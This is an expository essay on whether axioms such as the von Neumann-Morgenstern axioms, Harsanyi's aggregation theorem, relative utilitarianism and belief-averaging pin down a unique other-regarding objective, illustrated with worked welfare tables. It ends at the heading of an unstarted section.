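# Do a few axioms uniquely determine an other-regarding objective?

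## Other-regarding objectives and what a uniqueness theorem claims

An other-regarding objective is a ranking of outcomes that depends at least partly on how people other than the agent fare. A parent who weighs a child's schooling against a new car has one, and so does a government that compares tax policies by their effect on citizens' well-being. The best-known example is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham popularised in the eighteenth century. It ranks outcomes by the total well-being they contain. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have often studied such rankings axiomatically. They first state axioms, which are conditions an acceptable ranking should satisfy, and then work out which formulas satisfy them all. A characterisation is a theorem that a ranking satisfies given axioms if and only if it has a given form. Some characterisations identify a single ranking and others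 a large family, and writers use the word "unique" for both.

Suppose an agent must choose one of four options, each of which settles her own welfare and the welfare of one other person.

| Option | Own welfare | Other's welfare | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A purely self-interested agent chooses A. An agent who gives priority to whoever is worse off chooses B, one who maximises the sum chooses C, and one who puts the other person first chooses D. All four objectives are coherent and have a recognisable motive, but each leads to a different choice. A theorem that selected one of them from axioms everybody accepted would settle which to adopt, so it matters exactly what such theorems determine.

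### Preferences, lotteries and utility

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers one option to another when she judges it more desirable or more worth choosing. Her preferences are complete if she can compare any two options. They are transitive if, whenever she finds one option at least as good as a second and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third. For a finite set of options, these two properties guarantee that a utility function exists, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The self-interested agent ranks the options A, B, C, D from best to worst. Both 10, 4, 2, 0 and 100, 3, 2, 1 represent that ranking, because the sizes of the gaps between the numbers have no meaning when every outcome is certain.

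Lotteries give meaning to the gaps between utilities. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of their utilities. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring strength of preference by the risks an agent would accept. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. The two scales carry the same information, since u′ = 4u + 1, where u is a utility on the first scale and u′ is the corresponding utility on the second.

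This assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem derives that assumption from four axioms about preference: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity for lotteries means that if one outcome ranks between two others, some probability mix of those two is as good as it. Independence means that if an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, she also prefers a coin toss between p and r to a coin toss between q and r, for any third lottery r. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u.

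MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* contains a short proof. For every lottery p, there is exactly one number U(p) such that the agent is indifferent between p and a simple gamble that gives the best outcome with probability U(p) and the worst outcome otherwise. Since she prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, U ranks all lotteries as she does. If p and q are mixed with probabilities a and 1 − a, independence lets her replace each with its simple gamble, and the result has a total chance of aU(p) + (1 − a)U(q) of the best outcome. U is therefore linear in probabilities, which is the condition for it to be an expected utility.

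By the theorem's uniqueness clause, two functions u and ũ represent the same preferences over lotteries if and only if ũ = au + b with a > 0 (a positive affine transformation). Other transformations change these preferences, even if they keep the order of sure outcomes. For example, if the self-interested agent's utility equals her own welfare, she prefers a fair coin toss between A and D (expected utility 5) to B (utility 4). If her utility equals the square root of her welfare, she still ranks the sure options in the order A, B, C, D, but she now prefers B (utility 2) to the coin toss (expected utility about 1.58).

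Independence has well-known critics. In a version of Maurice Allais's 1953 example, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so no expected utility function fits both preferences. Any theorem about other-regarding objectives that assumes expected utility is open to the same objection.

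None of the four axioms concerns what the agent cares about. She can satisfy them all whether she ranks lotteries by the expected value of her own welfare, the other person's welfare, the sum of the two, or the lower of the two.

### Welfare, payoff and consumption

The numbers in the table measure welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call this "utility" and warn that it need not represent a person's actual preferences, because people can be irrational, ill-informed or altruistic. An altruistic agent who puts the other person first prefers D to C, although her welfare is 0 in D and 2 in C. A utility function that represents her preferences must rank D above C, so it cannot also measure her welfare.

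Welfare is different from consumption (the quantity of goods a person uses) and from payoff (the amount, usually of money, that a player receives in a game or an experiment). In *The Value of Limited Altruism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998) write x for a person's consumption of a resource and U(x) for the resulting welfare, and build the agent's objective from the U(x) terms. Suppose the agent divides 100 units of food between herself and one other person, and each person's welfare is the square root of the amount they eat. If she maximises total welfare, she gives each person 50 units. She does this because a unit of food adds more welfare for someone who has little, not because she values equality of welfare for its own sake. An objective can therefore look egalitarian in terms of food or money and still be a sum of welfare.

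### Degrees of priority for others

"Caring about others" and "putting others first" cover several objectives. Suppose an agent maximises own welfare + γ × other's welfare, where γ is the weight she puts on the other person. *The Value of Limited Altruism* calls her self-interested if γ = 0, limitedly altruistic if γ lies between 0 and 1, and perfectly altruistic if γ = 1. She could also give the other person more weight than herself, or give herself no weight. If she gives the other person strict priority, she uses her own welfare only to break ties in the other person's. Her ranking is then lexicographic, which means that a second criterion matters only when the first is tied.

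| Priority for the other person | Food given to the other, out of 100 | Choice among A–D |
|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 0 | A |
| Positive weight (γ = 1/2) | 20 | A |
| Equal weight (γ = 1) | 50 | C |
| More weight than oneself (γ = 3) | 90 | D |
| No weight on oneself | 100 | D |
| Strict priority | 100 | D |

With γ = 1/2 the agent gives away a fifth of the food, yet among the four options she chooses A, as an egoist would. She chooses A at any weight below 8/9, C at weights between 8/9 and 2, and D at larger weights. No value of γ leads her to choose B, so priority to the worse-off is a different kind of objective from altruism, however strong. Strict priority to the other person differs from zero weight on oneself only in ties. If the agent could also choose (1, 10), she would prefer it to D under strict priority but would be indifferent between them with no weight on herself.

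Giving others more weight does not always raise total welfare. Blackorby and colleagues show that moving the weights closer to equality has good consequences by the utilitarian standard when there are two groups, but may not when there are three. If an agent weights her family at 1, her friends at 1/2 and strangers at 1/3, giving friends more weight can draw resources away from strangers, who would benefit most from an extra unit. When the feasible options are unrestricted, some altruism can lead to lower total welfare than none.

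### The recurring axioms

The Pareto condition is, roughly, that if everyone prefers one option to another, the objective ranks it higher. Stated for welfare, it has three common versions. Under Pareto indifference, two options tie if everyone is equally well off in both. Under weak Pareto, an option is better if everyone is better off, so B is better than (3, 3). Strong Pareto combines Pareto indifference with the requirement that an option is better if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Maximin, which ranks options only by the worst-off person's welfare, satisfies weak Pareto but violates strong Pareto, because it ranks (12, 0) equal to A. None of these versions ranks any two of the four options, since every move between them makes somebody worse off. Stated for preferences, the condition can rank options that the welfare versions cannot. If the agent puts the other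 person first and the other person is selfish, both prefer D to C, so the objective must rank D higher.

Anonymity means that swapping which person gets which welfare level does not change the ranking. A and D differ only by such a swap, so they must tie. Anonymity therefore rules out both self-interest and putting the other first. Anyone who believes that agents may favour themselves, or that they owe others more than they owe themselves, has a reason to reject it.

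Separability means that people unaffected by a choice do not influence how the options rank. Suppose we add a bystander to options B and C. If the bystander has welfare 8 in both, maximin ranks B higher, because the lowest level is 4 in B and 2 in C. If the bystander has welfare 1 in both, the lowest level is 1 in both, so maximin ranks them equally. Maximin is therefore not separable, whereas the sum is.

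Continuity, applied here to welfare levels rather than probabilities, means that small enough changes in outcomes do not reverse a strict preference. An agent who gives strict priority to the other person violates it. With her own welfare listed first, she prefers (10, 10) to (0, 10), but her preference reverses if the other person's welfare in the first option falls at all, even to 9.999.

Interpersonal comparability is the assumption that one person's welfare levels or gains can be compared with another's. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not establish it. Two people can have identical preferences over every lottery of holidays even though Cardiff is a dream come true for one and "the best of a bad lot" for the other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If each person's numbers are fixed only up to a separate affine transformation, we may divide the other person's numbers by ten.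 The sums become 10, 4.4, 2.9 and 1, and the best option by total welfare changes from C to A. If we instead add 5 to each of the other person's numbers, C keeps the highest sum, but maximin now ranks A above B. Ranking by total welfare therefore requires comparable gains and losses, while maximin requires comparable levels.

No such rescaling changes how self-interest or putting the other first ranks outcomes, because each uses only one person's utilities. This is an instance of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) restates the theorem as saying that a welfare ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and makes no interpersonal comparisons must have a dictator, a person whose strict gain always decides the ranking. The result still holds when each person's utility is measured on a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, because this makes utilities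 cardinal but not comparable between people.

### Three meanings of "unique"

Uniqueness of scale concerns the numbers that represent a ranking somebody already has:

ũ = au + b, with a > 0.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem provides only this kind of uniqueness. An egoist and a utilitarian each have a utility function that is unique in this sense, but they still disagree about A and C.

Uniqueness of family means that the axioms fix the shape of the formula but leave parameters or weights free. For three or more people, Blackorby and colleagues show in their 1999 survey that a ranking satisfies continuity, anonymity, strong Pareto and separability if and only if it ranks outcomes by

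g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g is some continuous, increasing function. The choice of g makes a large difference. Give a third person welfare 5 in all four options, so that separability lets us ignore them. With g(u) = u, C is best. With g(u) = 1 − e⁻ᵘ, which counts gains to badly off people more heavily, B scores 1.96 and C 1.86, so B is best. With g(u) = u³, A and D tie for first place at 1,000 against 737 for C. These four axioms, then, are compatible with any of the options coming out on top, alone or in a tie. Harsanyi's theorem, which arrives at a weighted sum of utilities, leaves the weights open in a similar way.

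Uniqueness of objective means that exactly one ranking remains, for instance the ranking by

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

One way to single out the plain sum is to add an axiom about measurement to the four above, requiring that the ranking not change when everyone's welfare numbers undergo the same positive affine transformation. This rules out the exponential g, whose choice switches from B to C when all the welfare numbers are divided by ten. It also rules out the cubic g, whose ranking is unaffected by a change of unit but not by a change of zero, since adding 100 to every number moves C above A and D. Blackorby and colleagues count this in favour of utilitarianism, since other choices of g need richer welfare information that is hard to justify. Their argument depends on the premise that welfare has no natural zero. But later in the same survey they define zero as the level at which a life is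 neutral for the person living it, and if zero has that meaning, the case against the cubic g no longer holds.

They also prove a characterisation that assumes nothing about measurement. It needs only weak Pareto and an axiom they call incremental equity, under which a given change in one person's welfare is equally good whoever receives it. From (2, 5.5), adding 3.5 to the other person's welfare gives C, and adding it to the agent's gives (5.5, 5.5), so those two outcomes tie. By the same reasoning, A and D tie with (5, 5). Weak Pareto ranks (5.5, 5.5) above (5, 5), and (5, 5) above B, so C comes first, A and D tie for second and B is last. The derivation is valid, but incremental equity by itself implies indifference to every transfer of welfare that keeps the total constant. Someone who favours B because it is equal will object to the first step, where C ties with (5.5, 5.5).

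## Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

Incremental equity comes close to assuming that welfare should be added. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived addition from axioms about risk and unanimity that mention neither sums nor transfers. He imagined a benevolent observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group. If she and everyone in the group obey expected utility theory, and she is indifferent between two lotteries whenever they all are, she must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of their utilities. Economists and philosophers still disagree about what this sum measures and how to set its weights.

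### The aggregation theorem

Let u₁, …, uₙ be von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility functions for the n people and u₀ one for the observer. Harsanyi's condition is Pareto indifference applied to lotteries: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) state the theorem in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, there are then numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

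u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

An example from Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, helps to show where the addition comes from. Three people have these utilities for four outcomes:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A coin toss between W and X gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a coin toss between Y and Z. All three people are indifferent between the two tosses, so the observer must be too. Since she also obeys expected utility, u₀(W) + u₀(X) = u₀(Y) + u₀(Z). An observer who valued each outcome by the lowest utility in its column would violate this equation, because her values add up to 0 for W and X and to 0.3 for Y and Z.

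The general proof works the same way. Each lottery has a vector listing everyone's expected utility. Under Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same vector have the same value for the observer, so her expected utility is a function F of the vector. Mixing two lotteries in any proportions mixes their vectors and the observer's expected utilities in the same proportions. F is therefore linear apart from a constant, and its coefficients are the weights. According to Peitler and Schlag, Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, and later authors gave several correct ones.

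If the weights are positive, the theorem excludes some attractive choices. Take the earlier options A (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (2, 9) and D (0, 10), and suppose these numbers are now the VNM utilities of the agent and the other person. No positive weights rank B first. A coin toss between A and C gives the two people expected utilities of 6 and 4.5, so both prefer it to B. But an observer who ranks B above both A and C must, by independence, also rank B above the toss, contrary to both people's preferences.

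Pareto indifference does not make the observer benevolent. She satisfies it if she puts all the weight on one person, gives everyone a negative weight, or is indifferent to everything. Weak Pareto rules out the last two cases, provided there is at least one pair of lotteries for which everyone strictly prefers the same one, but it still allows a dictator. Under strong Pareto, we can choose weights that are all positive. For example, if one person prefers one lottery to another and everyone else is indifferent, the observer must share that person's preference, so that person's weight must be positive.

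Weak Pareto can also replace Pareto indifference. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about how an AI should combine people's preferences, contains a short proof. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they were better informed.) Suppose everyone is indifferent between p and q, and everyone prefers r to s. Mix a small chance of r into p and the same chance of s into q. Everyone prefers the altered p, so the observer does too, however small the chance. By continuity, she cannot prefer q to p. Swapping p and q shows that she cannot prefer p to q either.

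### Scales, weights and the impartial observer

Suppose the observer's utility is u₁ + u₂. If we double person 2's scale, so that v₂ = 2u₂, her utility becomes u₁ + ½v₂. Her ranking has not changed, but person 2's weight has halved. By the same method we can choose scales on which every weight equals 1, as Greaves does when stating the theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until something else fixes the scales. As with the weight γ earlier, different positive weights put A, C or D first, and Harsanyi's axioms do not favour any of the three.

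Fleurbaey and Mongin state that, for one observer and one choice of scales, the weights are unique if and only if the utility functions are affinely independent, meaning that none of them equals a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. The utilities of the three people in the table are not affinely independent, because u₂ + u₃ = 0.2u₁ + 0.9 in every column. An observer who adds up all three utilities has u₀ = 1.2u₁ + 0.9, so she ranks all lotteries as person 1 does. The weights (1, 1, 1), (1.2, 0, 0) and (−0.2, 7, 7) all represent her ranking. Hosoya (2023) likewise warns in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* that the Pareto criterion guarantees that some set of positive weights exists, but not that every correct set is positive.

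Even where one observer's weights are unique, another observer can satisfy the same axioms with different weights, so Harsanyi's theorem determines a unique family of objectives rather than a single objective.

Harsanyi had suggested a way to equalise the weights in 1953. His impartial observer does not know which member of society she will be and has an equal chance of being each of them. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, set out the argument. The observer faces an identity lottery, which makes her person i with probability zᵢ, together with a lottery ℓ over outcomes. When she imagines being person i for certain, she adopts that person's preferences (the acceptance principle). If she and everyone else obey expected utility, she maximises

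z₁U₁(ℓ) + z₂U₂(ℓ) + … + zₙUₙ(ℓ),

where Uᵢ(ℓ) is person i's expected utility. With equal chances, every zᵢ is 1/n.

Equal probabilities do not fix the weights, because the scales of the Uᵢ still depend on the observer's judgement. She has to compare being one person in one outcome with being another person in another outcome, and the acceptance principle does not specify how. Even if she gives each identity a probability of one half, she chooses C if she thinks the gap between A and D matters equally to the agent and the other person, and D if she thinks it matters three times as much to the other person.

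John Rawls kept the idea of choosing without knowing who one is but replaced expected utility with maximin, which selects B. John Roemer and others object to the set-up itself, arguing that an observer who might turn out to be anybody is only looking after herself, and that such prudence is no basis for a theory of justice.

### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi regarded his theorems as a justification of utilitarianism. Amartya Sen replied that the aggregation theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity". A VNM utility function summarises how a person chooses between lotteries, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare.

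The difference can affect choices. Suppose the numbers for A to D measure welfare, and both people are cautious, with VNM utility 1 − e⁻ʷ at welfare w. An observer who adds up VNM utilities then ranks the options as the exponential g did earlier, with B above C, although C has more total welfare. She satisfies all of Harsanyi's axioms, but in terms of welfare she gives priority to the worse off.

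John Weymark added in 1991 that the linear form is a matter of convention. We could equally represent each person's ranking of lotteries by e raised to the power of their expected utility. An observer who maximised a sum on the old scale would maximise a product on the new one, though their preferences would be the same.

Harsanyi answered that anyone who accepts the axioms has to choose policies by maximising a weighted sum of VNM utilities anyway. He wrote that refusing to call those utilities welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen held that he could judge levels of welfare and the differences between them by introspection, without reference to anyone's choices under risk.

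Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the word "well-being" was never precise enough to support Sen's objection. If somebody asks for a cube "twice as big", they could mean twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She suggests that talk of one gain in well-being being twice another was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise by tying it to VNM utility. Her argument is persuasive if we have no other way to judge the size of a person's gains. Someone who thinks that a cautious person and a bold one can gain equally from the same treatment believes that we do have another way. The dispute makes little difference to how much the axioms determine, because they permit the same family of rankings whether we call those rankings weighted utilitarian or say that they give priority to the worse off.

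Fleurbaey and Mongin try to meet Sen on his own terms. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already has measures of welfare w₁, …, wₙ and ranks sure outcomes by their sum. Each wᵢ orders sure outcomes as person i does, but it need not be a VNM utility. They then assume that this utilitarian can extend her ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies expected utility and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, her VNM utility is a weighted sum of everyone's VNM utilities. Since she ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, it is also an increasing function f of that total. So

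f(w₁ + … + wₙ) = f₁(w₁) + … + fₙ(wₙ),

where fᵢ(wᵢ) is person i's VNM utility multiplied by its weight. If the functions are continuous and people's welfare levels can vary independently, the only solutions are straight lines with a common slope. Each wᵢ is therefore a VNM utility after all, and any observer who satisfies Harsanyi's axioms maximises a weighted sum of welfare.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about lotteries. Suppose person 1's VNM utility is the square root of her welfare, so that she is indifferent between welfare 4 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 16. Person 2 has welfare 9 in either case. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare prefers the toss (17 against 13), although both people are indifferent. The utilitarian could be cautious too and maximise the expected square root of total welfare. She would then be indifferent if person 2 had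 welfare 0, but with person 2 at 9 she still prefers the toss (4 against 3.61). No function of total welfare agrees with person 1 about every gamble at every level of person 2's welfare. A utilitarian who believes that people are cautious about welfare must therefore give up expected utility or Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that there may be good reasons to do so, but they claim that a critic has to argue against those conditions and cannot dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to utilitarianism.

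Hosoya obtains a similar result for a measure of welfare based on comparing improvements, such as whether moving from y to x helps a person more than moving from w to z. If a society satisfies Harsanyi's conditions and their counterparts for improvements, along with some technical assumptions, the two kinds of utility must coincide. Hosoya finds this suspicious because the two notions seem unrelated, so one of Harsanyi's axioms must be much stronger than it looks. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he thinks their proposal still falls short as a normative argument.

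### Fair chances and equal outcomes

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's requirement that the observer obey expected utility. In *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal considers one kidney and two patients, each of whom has utility 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. If the observer gives it to either patient, the utilities sum to 1. If she tosses a coin, each patient has an expected utility of ½, and the sum is still 1. Harsanyi's observer is therefore indifferent between the three policies. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both patients a "fair shake".

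This preference violates independence. As Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) point out, it also violates state dominance, the principle that one option is no better than another if its result is no better however chance turns out. Whichever way the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney, and the observer considers that result exactly as good as giving the kidney to a patient without the coin toss.

A defender of expected utility can reply that the toss does lead to different outcomes. In Broome's theory, as *Treating Broome Fairly* summarises it, fairness means treating equal claims equally, so it depends on how one person's treatment compares with another's. On this view, a patient can complain of unfairness if the hospital simply passes them over, but not if they lose a fair toss. If unfairness is part of the outcome and counts against it, independence no longer requires a tie. But this reply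 creates two problems. The theorem ranges over all lotteries on its outcomes, which would now include one that gives "losing a fair toss" for certain. And the more detail the outcomes include, the fewer preferences the axioms exclude.

Bradley (2014), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, suggests instead that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that raising a patient's chance of the kidney from zero to one half is worth more than raising it from one half to certainty. If a chance p of the kidney has value √p, a coin toss between two patients is worth about 0.71 to each and 1.41 in total, while giving the kidney to one of them outright is worth 1. But patients who value chances this way don't obey expected utility theory, so Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to them.

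Grant and colleagues keep the individuals' expected utilities and relax the axioms for the impartial observer. She may apply an increasing function φ to each person's expected utility before averaging. If φ is the square root, the toss scores 0.71 and an outright gift scores 0.5.

Someone who cares about fair chances need not care about equal outcomes. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, discuss an example by Roger Myerson in which a fair coin decides between two states:

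| | Prospect f: Ann | Prospect f: Bob | Prospect g: Ann | Prospect g: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ann and Bob each have the same chances in f as in g. Harsanyi's observer is therefore indifferent between f and g, as is an observer who applies φ to expected utilities. An egalitarian may prefer f because it guarantees that Ann and Bob end up equal.

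Marc Fleurbaey's proposal captures that preference. In each state, the observer finds the utility level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. She then takes the expected value of those levels. With the square root as φ, the state in which one person has 1 and the other has 0 is as good as both having 0.25. Prospect g is therefore worth 0.25, and prospect f is worth 0.5. But in the kidney case, this observer values the toss and the outright gift at 0.25 each, so she gives no weight to fair chances. Grant and colleagues prove that if there are at least three people and their preferences are varied enough, only utilitarians belong to both of these families.

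Fleurbaey's observer can also oppose everyone. If we add 0.01 to every payoff in g, Ann and Bob both prefer the improved g to f, but the observer still prefers f, which she values at 0.5 against about 0.31 for the improved g. An egalitarian can answer that Ann and Bob each consider only their own chances, whereas the observer knows that one of them is certain to end up behind.

Giving up expected utility is not enough to escape addition. Gustafsson and colleagues assume state dominance for society, and for individuals only that a prospect is at least as good if it leaves nobody with a higher chance of falling at or below any given level of welfare. With at least three people, continuity and two further conditions, it follows that society must maximise the expected value of

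φ₁(w₁) + φ₂(w₂) + … + φₙ(wₙ).

The φᵢ can be any continuous, increasing functions, so this family is even larger than the set of weighted sums of welfare. Their theorem also helps identify the source of the disagreement, since Diamond has to reject state dominance, while an egalitarian who prefers f to g has to reject the condition on individuals' chances.

### Rescaling each utility from 0 to 1

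None of these arguments determines the weights. Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single set of preferences, so an observer could give a person weight 1 today and weight 5 tomorrow because that person's tastes have changed. Mongin (1994) recalls that Sen asked for weights that stay the same when utilities change, and proves a version of the theorem that covers many sets of preferences at once. To fix the weights, we need an axiom that connects the observer's rankings across different sets of preferences, or another source of weights, such as people's concern for one another.

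Relative utilitarianism assigns utility 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best, then adds up everyone's utilities. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens characterised it in 1999. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) describes their axioms as roughly weaker versions of those in Arrow's theorem. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives lets the social ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens let it depend on strength of preference, as measured by lotteries. They require only that preferences over redundant options make no difference, where an option is redundant if some other option is exactly as good for everyone.

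Peitler and Schlag use an example by David Pearce to show why Arrow's condition is too strict. A carer must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x, and Arrow's condition prevents the carer from considering anything else. If the carer could also consider the possibility of each of the other children dying, each child's outcome could be scored from 0 for death to 1 for 1,001 toys. Losing one toy would lower a child's score by a tiny amount, say 0.001, so x would score 4 in total and y nearly 5.

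Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems, both of which assume expected utility, strong Pareto, anonymity and at least 2n + 4 possible options. Anonymity here means that the social ranking stays the same if people swap preferences. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. In one theorem, the social ranking must not depend on which options are available, but it may depend on preferences about unavailable options that are not comparable to the rest. We then have to rescale over all possible options. In the other, the ranking may depend on which options are available but not on preferences about unavailable ones, and we have to rescale over the available options only. When only x and y are available, rescaling over just those two turns the kindergarten decision into a majority vote, so the fifth child dies.

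Extreme outcomes can also distort a choice. When A, B, C and D are the only possible outcomes, both people's utilities already run from 0 to 10, so relative utilitarianism selects C. The possibilities could also include an outcome E that is tolerable for the agent but catastrophic for the other person.

| Option | Agent's utility | Other's utility | Rescaled sum without E | Rescaled sum with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
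| A | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E | 5 | −90 | – | 0.50 |

The other person's utility now ranges over 100 units instead of 10, so each unit counts for a tenth of what it did before, while the agent's range has not changed. The best option switches from C to A, even though E comes last and nobody's preferences among A, B, C and D have changed. Adding a moderate outcome such as (5, 5) would have made no difference, because it lies inside both ranges.

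If we rescale over all possible options, E has this effect even when nobody can bring it about, whereas if we rescale over the menu, E has the effect only when it is available. Peitler and Schlag criticise a related theory by Yves Sprumont because a planner who could pick the relevant set could justify nearly any decision. Their own axioms determine how to use the set of possible options but take that set as given, so whoever chooses it still has some of that power.

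Rescaling also assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone. VNM utility cannot support this assumption, because two people can have identical preferences over lotteries even though one stands to gain far more, as in the earlier holiday example. The 0-to-1 scale is a convention for treating people equally, and the axioms justify it only for those who accept that we may use no information except people's preferences.

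### People who disagree about the probabilities

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. When people hold different beliefs, the Pareto condition can fail in a new way, which Brandl illustrates with two agents. A risky act leads to outcome K in state 1 and L in state 2, while a safe act leads to M in both.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of K | Utility of L | Utility of M | Risky act | Safe act |
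|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 2 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Agent 1 is indifferent and agent 2 prefers the risky act, so under strong Pareto society must prefer it too. But each agent likes the risky act only because they expect their own favourite outcome, and they cannot both be right. If both thought the two states equally likely, the risky act would be worth 0.5 to each and both would prefer the safe one. Mongin called such agreement a spurious unanimity. He had proved in 1995 that if people and society all maximise expected utility with their own beliefs, the full Pareto condition makes society's preferences match one person's, unless everyone shares the same beliefs or the same utility function.

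Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler avoided this in 2004 by applying the Pareto condition only to acts with outcomes to which everyone assigns the same probabilities. Society's utility is then a linear combination of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its belief is a combination of individual beliefs, but the axioms do not determine the weights in either combination.

Brandl closes the gap with six axioms. The main new one, restricted monotonicity, covers an agent who had no preferences and then acquires some. If society was indifferent between two acts, it should adopt the agent's new preference between them, provided the agent's new belief and society's old belief assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of each act. Three more axioms require that society be indifferent if everyone is, that no agent can impose a belief on society, and that continuity holds.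 These four imply weighted combinations in which each agent's weights depend only on that agent's preferences. A version of Dhillon and Mertens's independence axiom makes the weights constant for utilities on the 0-to-1 scale, and anonymity makes them equal.

Society then averages the beliefs and adds up the rescaled utilities. In the example, it considers the two states equally likely and assigns utility 1 to K, 1 to L and 1.7 to M. It therefore chooses the safe act (1.7 against 1), even though agent 2 prefers the risky one and agent 1 is indifferent. The formula is unique, but it gives an uninformed belief as much influence as an expert's, and equal treatment is easier to defend for people's interests than for their opinions about facts.

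### An independence axiom without lotteries

*Aggregating Welfare Gains* (Eden 2020), a Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) paper, does not use lotteries. People have ordinal preferences over bundles of goods, and economists measure each person's gain from a policy. On Robert Lucas's measure, the gain λ is the proportional increase in everything a person consumes that would be as good for her as the policy.

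Eden imposes strong Pareto and two other axioms. Independence of irrelevant variations requires that, given everyone's bundles before and after a policy, their preferences affect its ranking only through these measured gains. Weak anonymity requires society to be indifferent if two people with the same preferences swap bundles. Eden proves that, for a given measure of gains and a given set of admissible preferences, at most one rule satisfies all three axioms.

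A rule can satisfy the axioms only if each person's utility can be written as the sum of two parts. The first part is the same function for everybody and measures progress along the path that defines the gains, such as a proportional increase in all goods. The second part may vary from person to person but depends only on which path the bundle lies on. If we allow all continuous preferences for more over less, not every utility can be written this way, so no rule satisfies the axioms.

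A rule does exist if preferences are homothetic, which means that a person who prefers one bundle to another still does so when both grow by the same factor. On Lucas's measure, a policy is then an improvement if and only if

(1 + λ₁)(1 + λ₂)…(1 + λₙ) > 1.

If one person gains 50% and another loses 30%, the product is 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 and the policy is worthwhile. If the loss is 40%, the product is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and the policy is not worthwhile.

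Eden's axioms leave a single ranking for each way of measuring gains, but they do not determine which measure to use. Suppose each person's utility is the sum of a term for consumption, which is the same function for everyone, and a term for leisure multiplied by a personal factor α. If we measure gains as proportional increases in consumption, the axioms require us to add up these utilities. If we measure them as increases in leisure, we have to divide each person's utility by α before adding, so people who care more about leisure count for less.

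## Putting others, or the worst-off, strictly first

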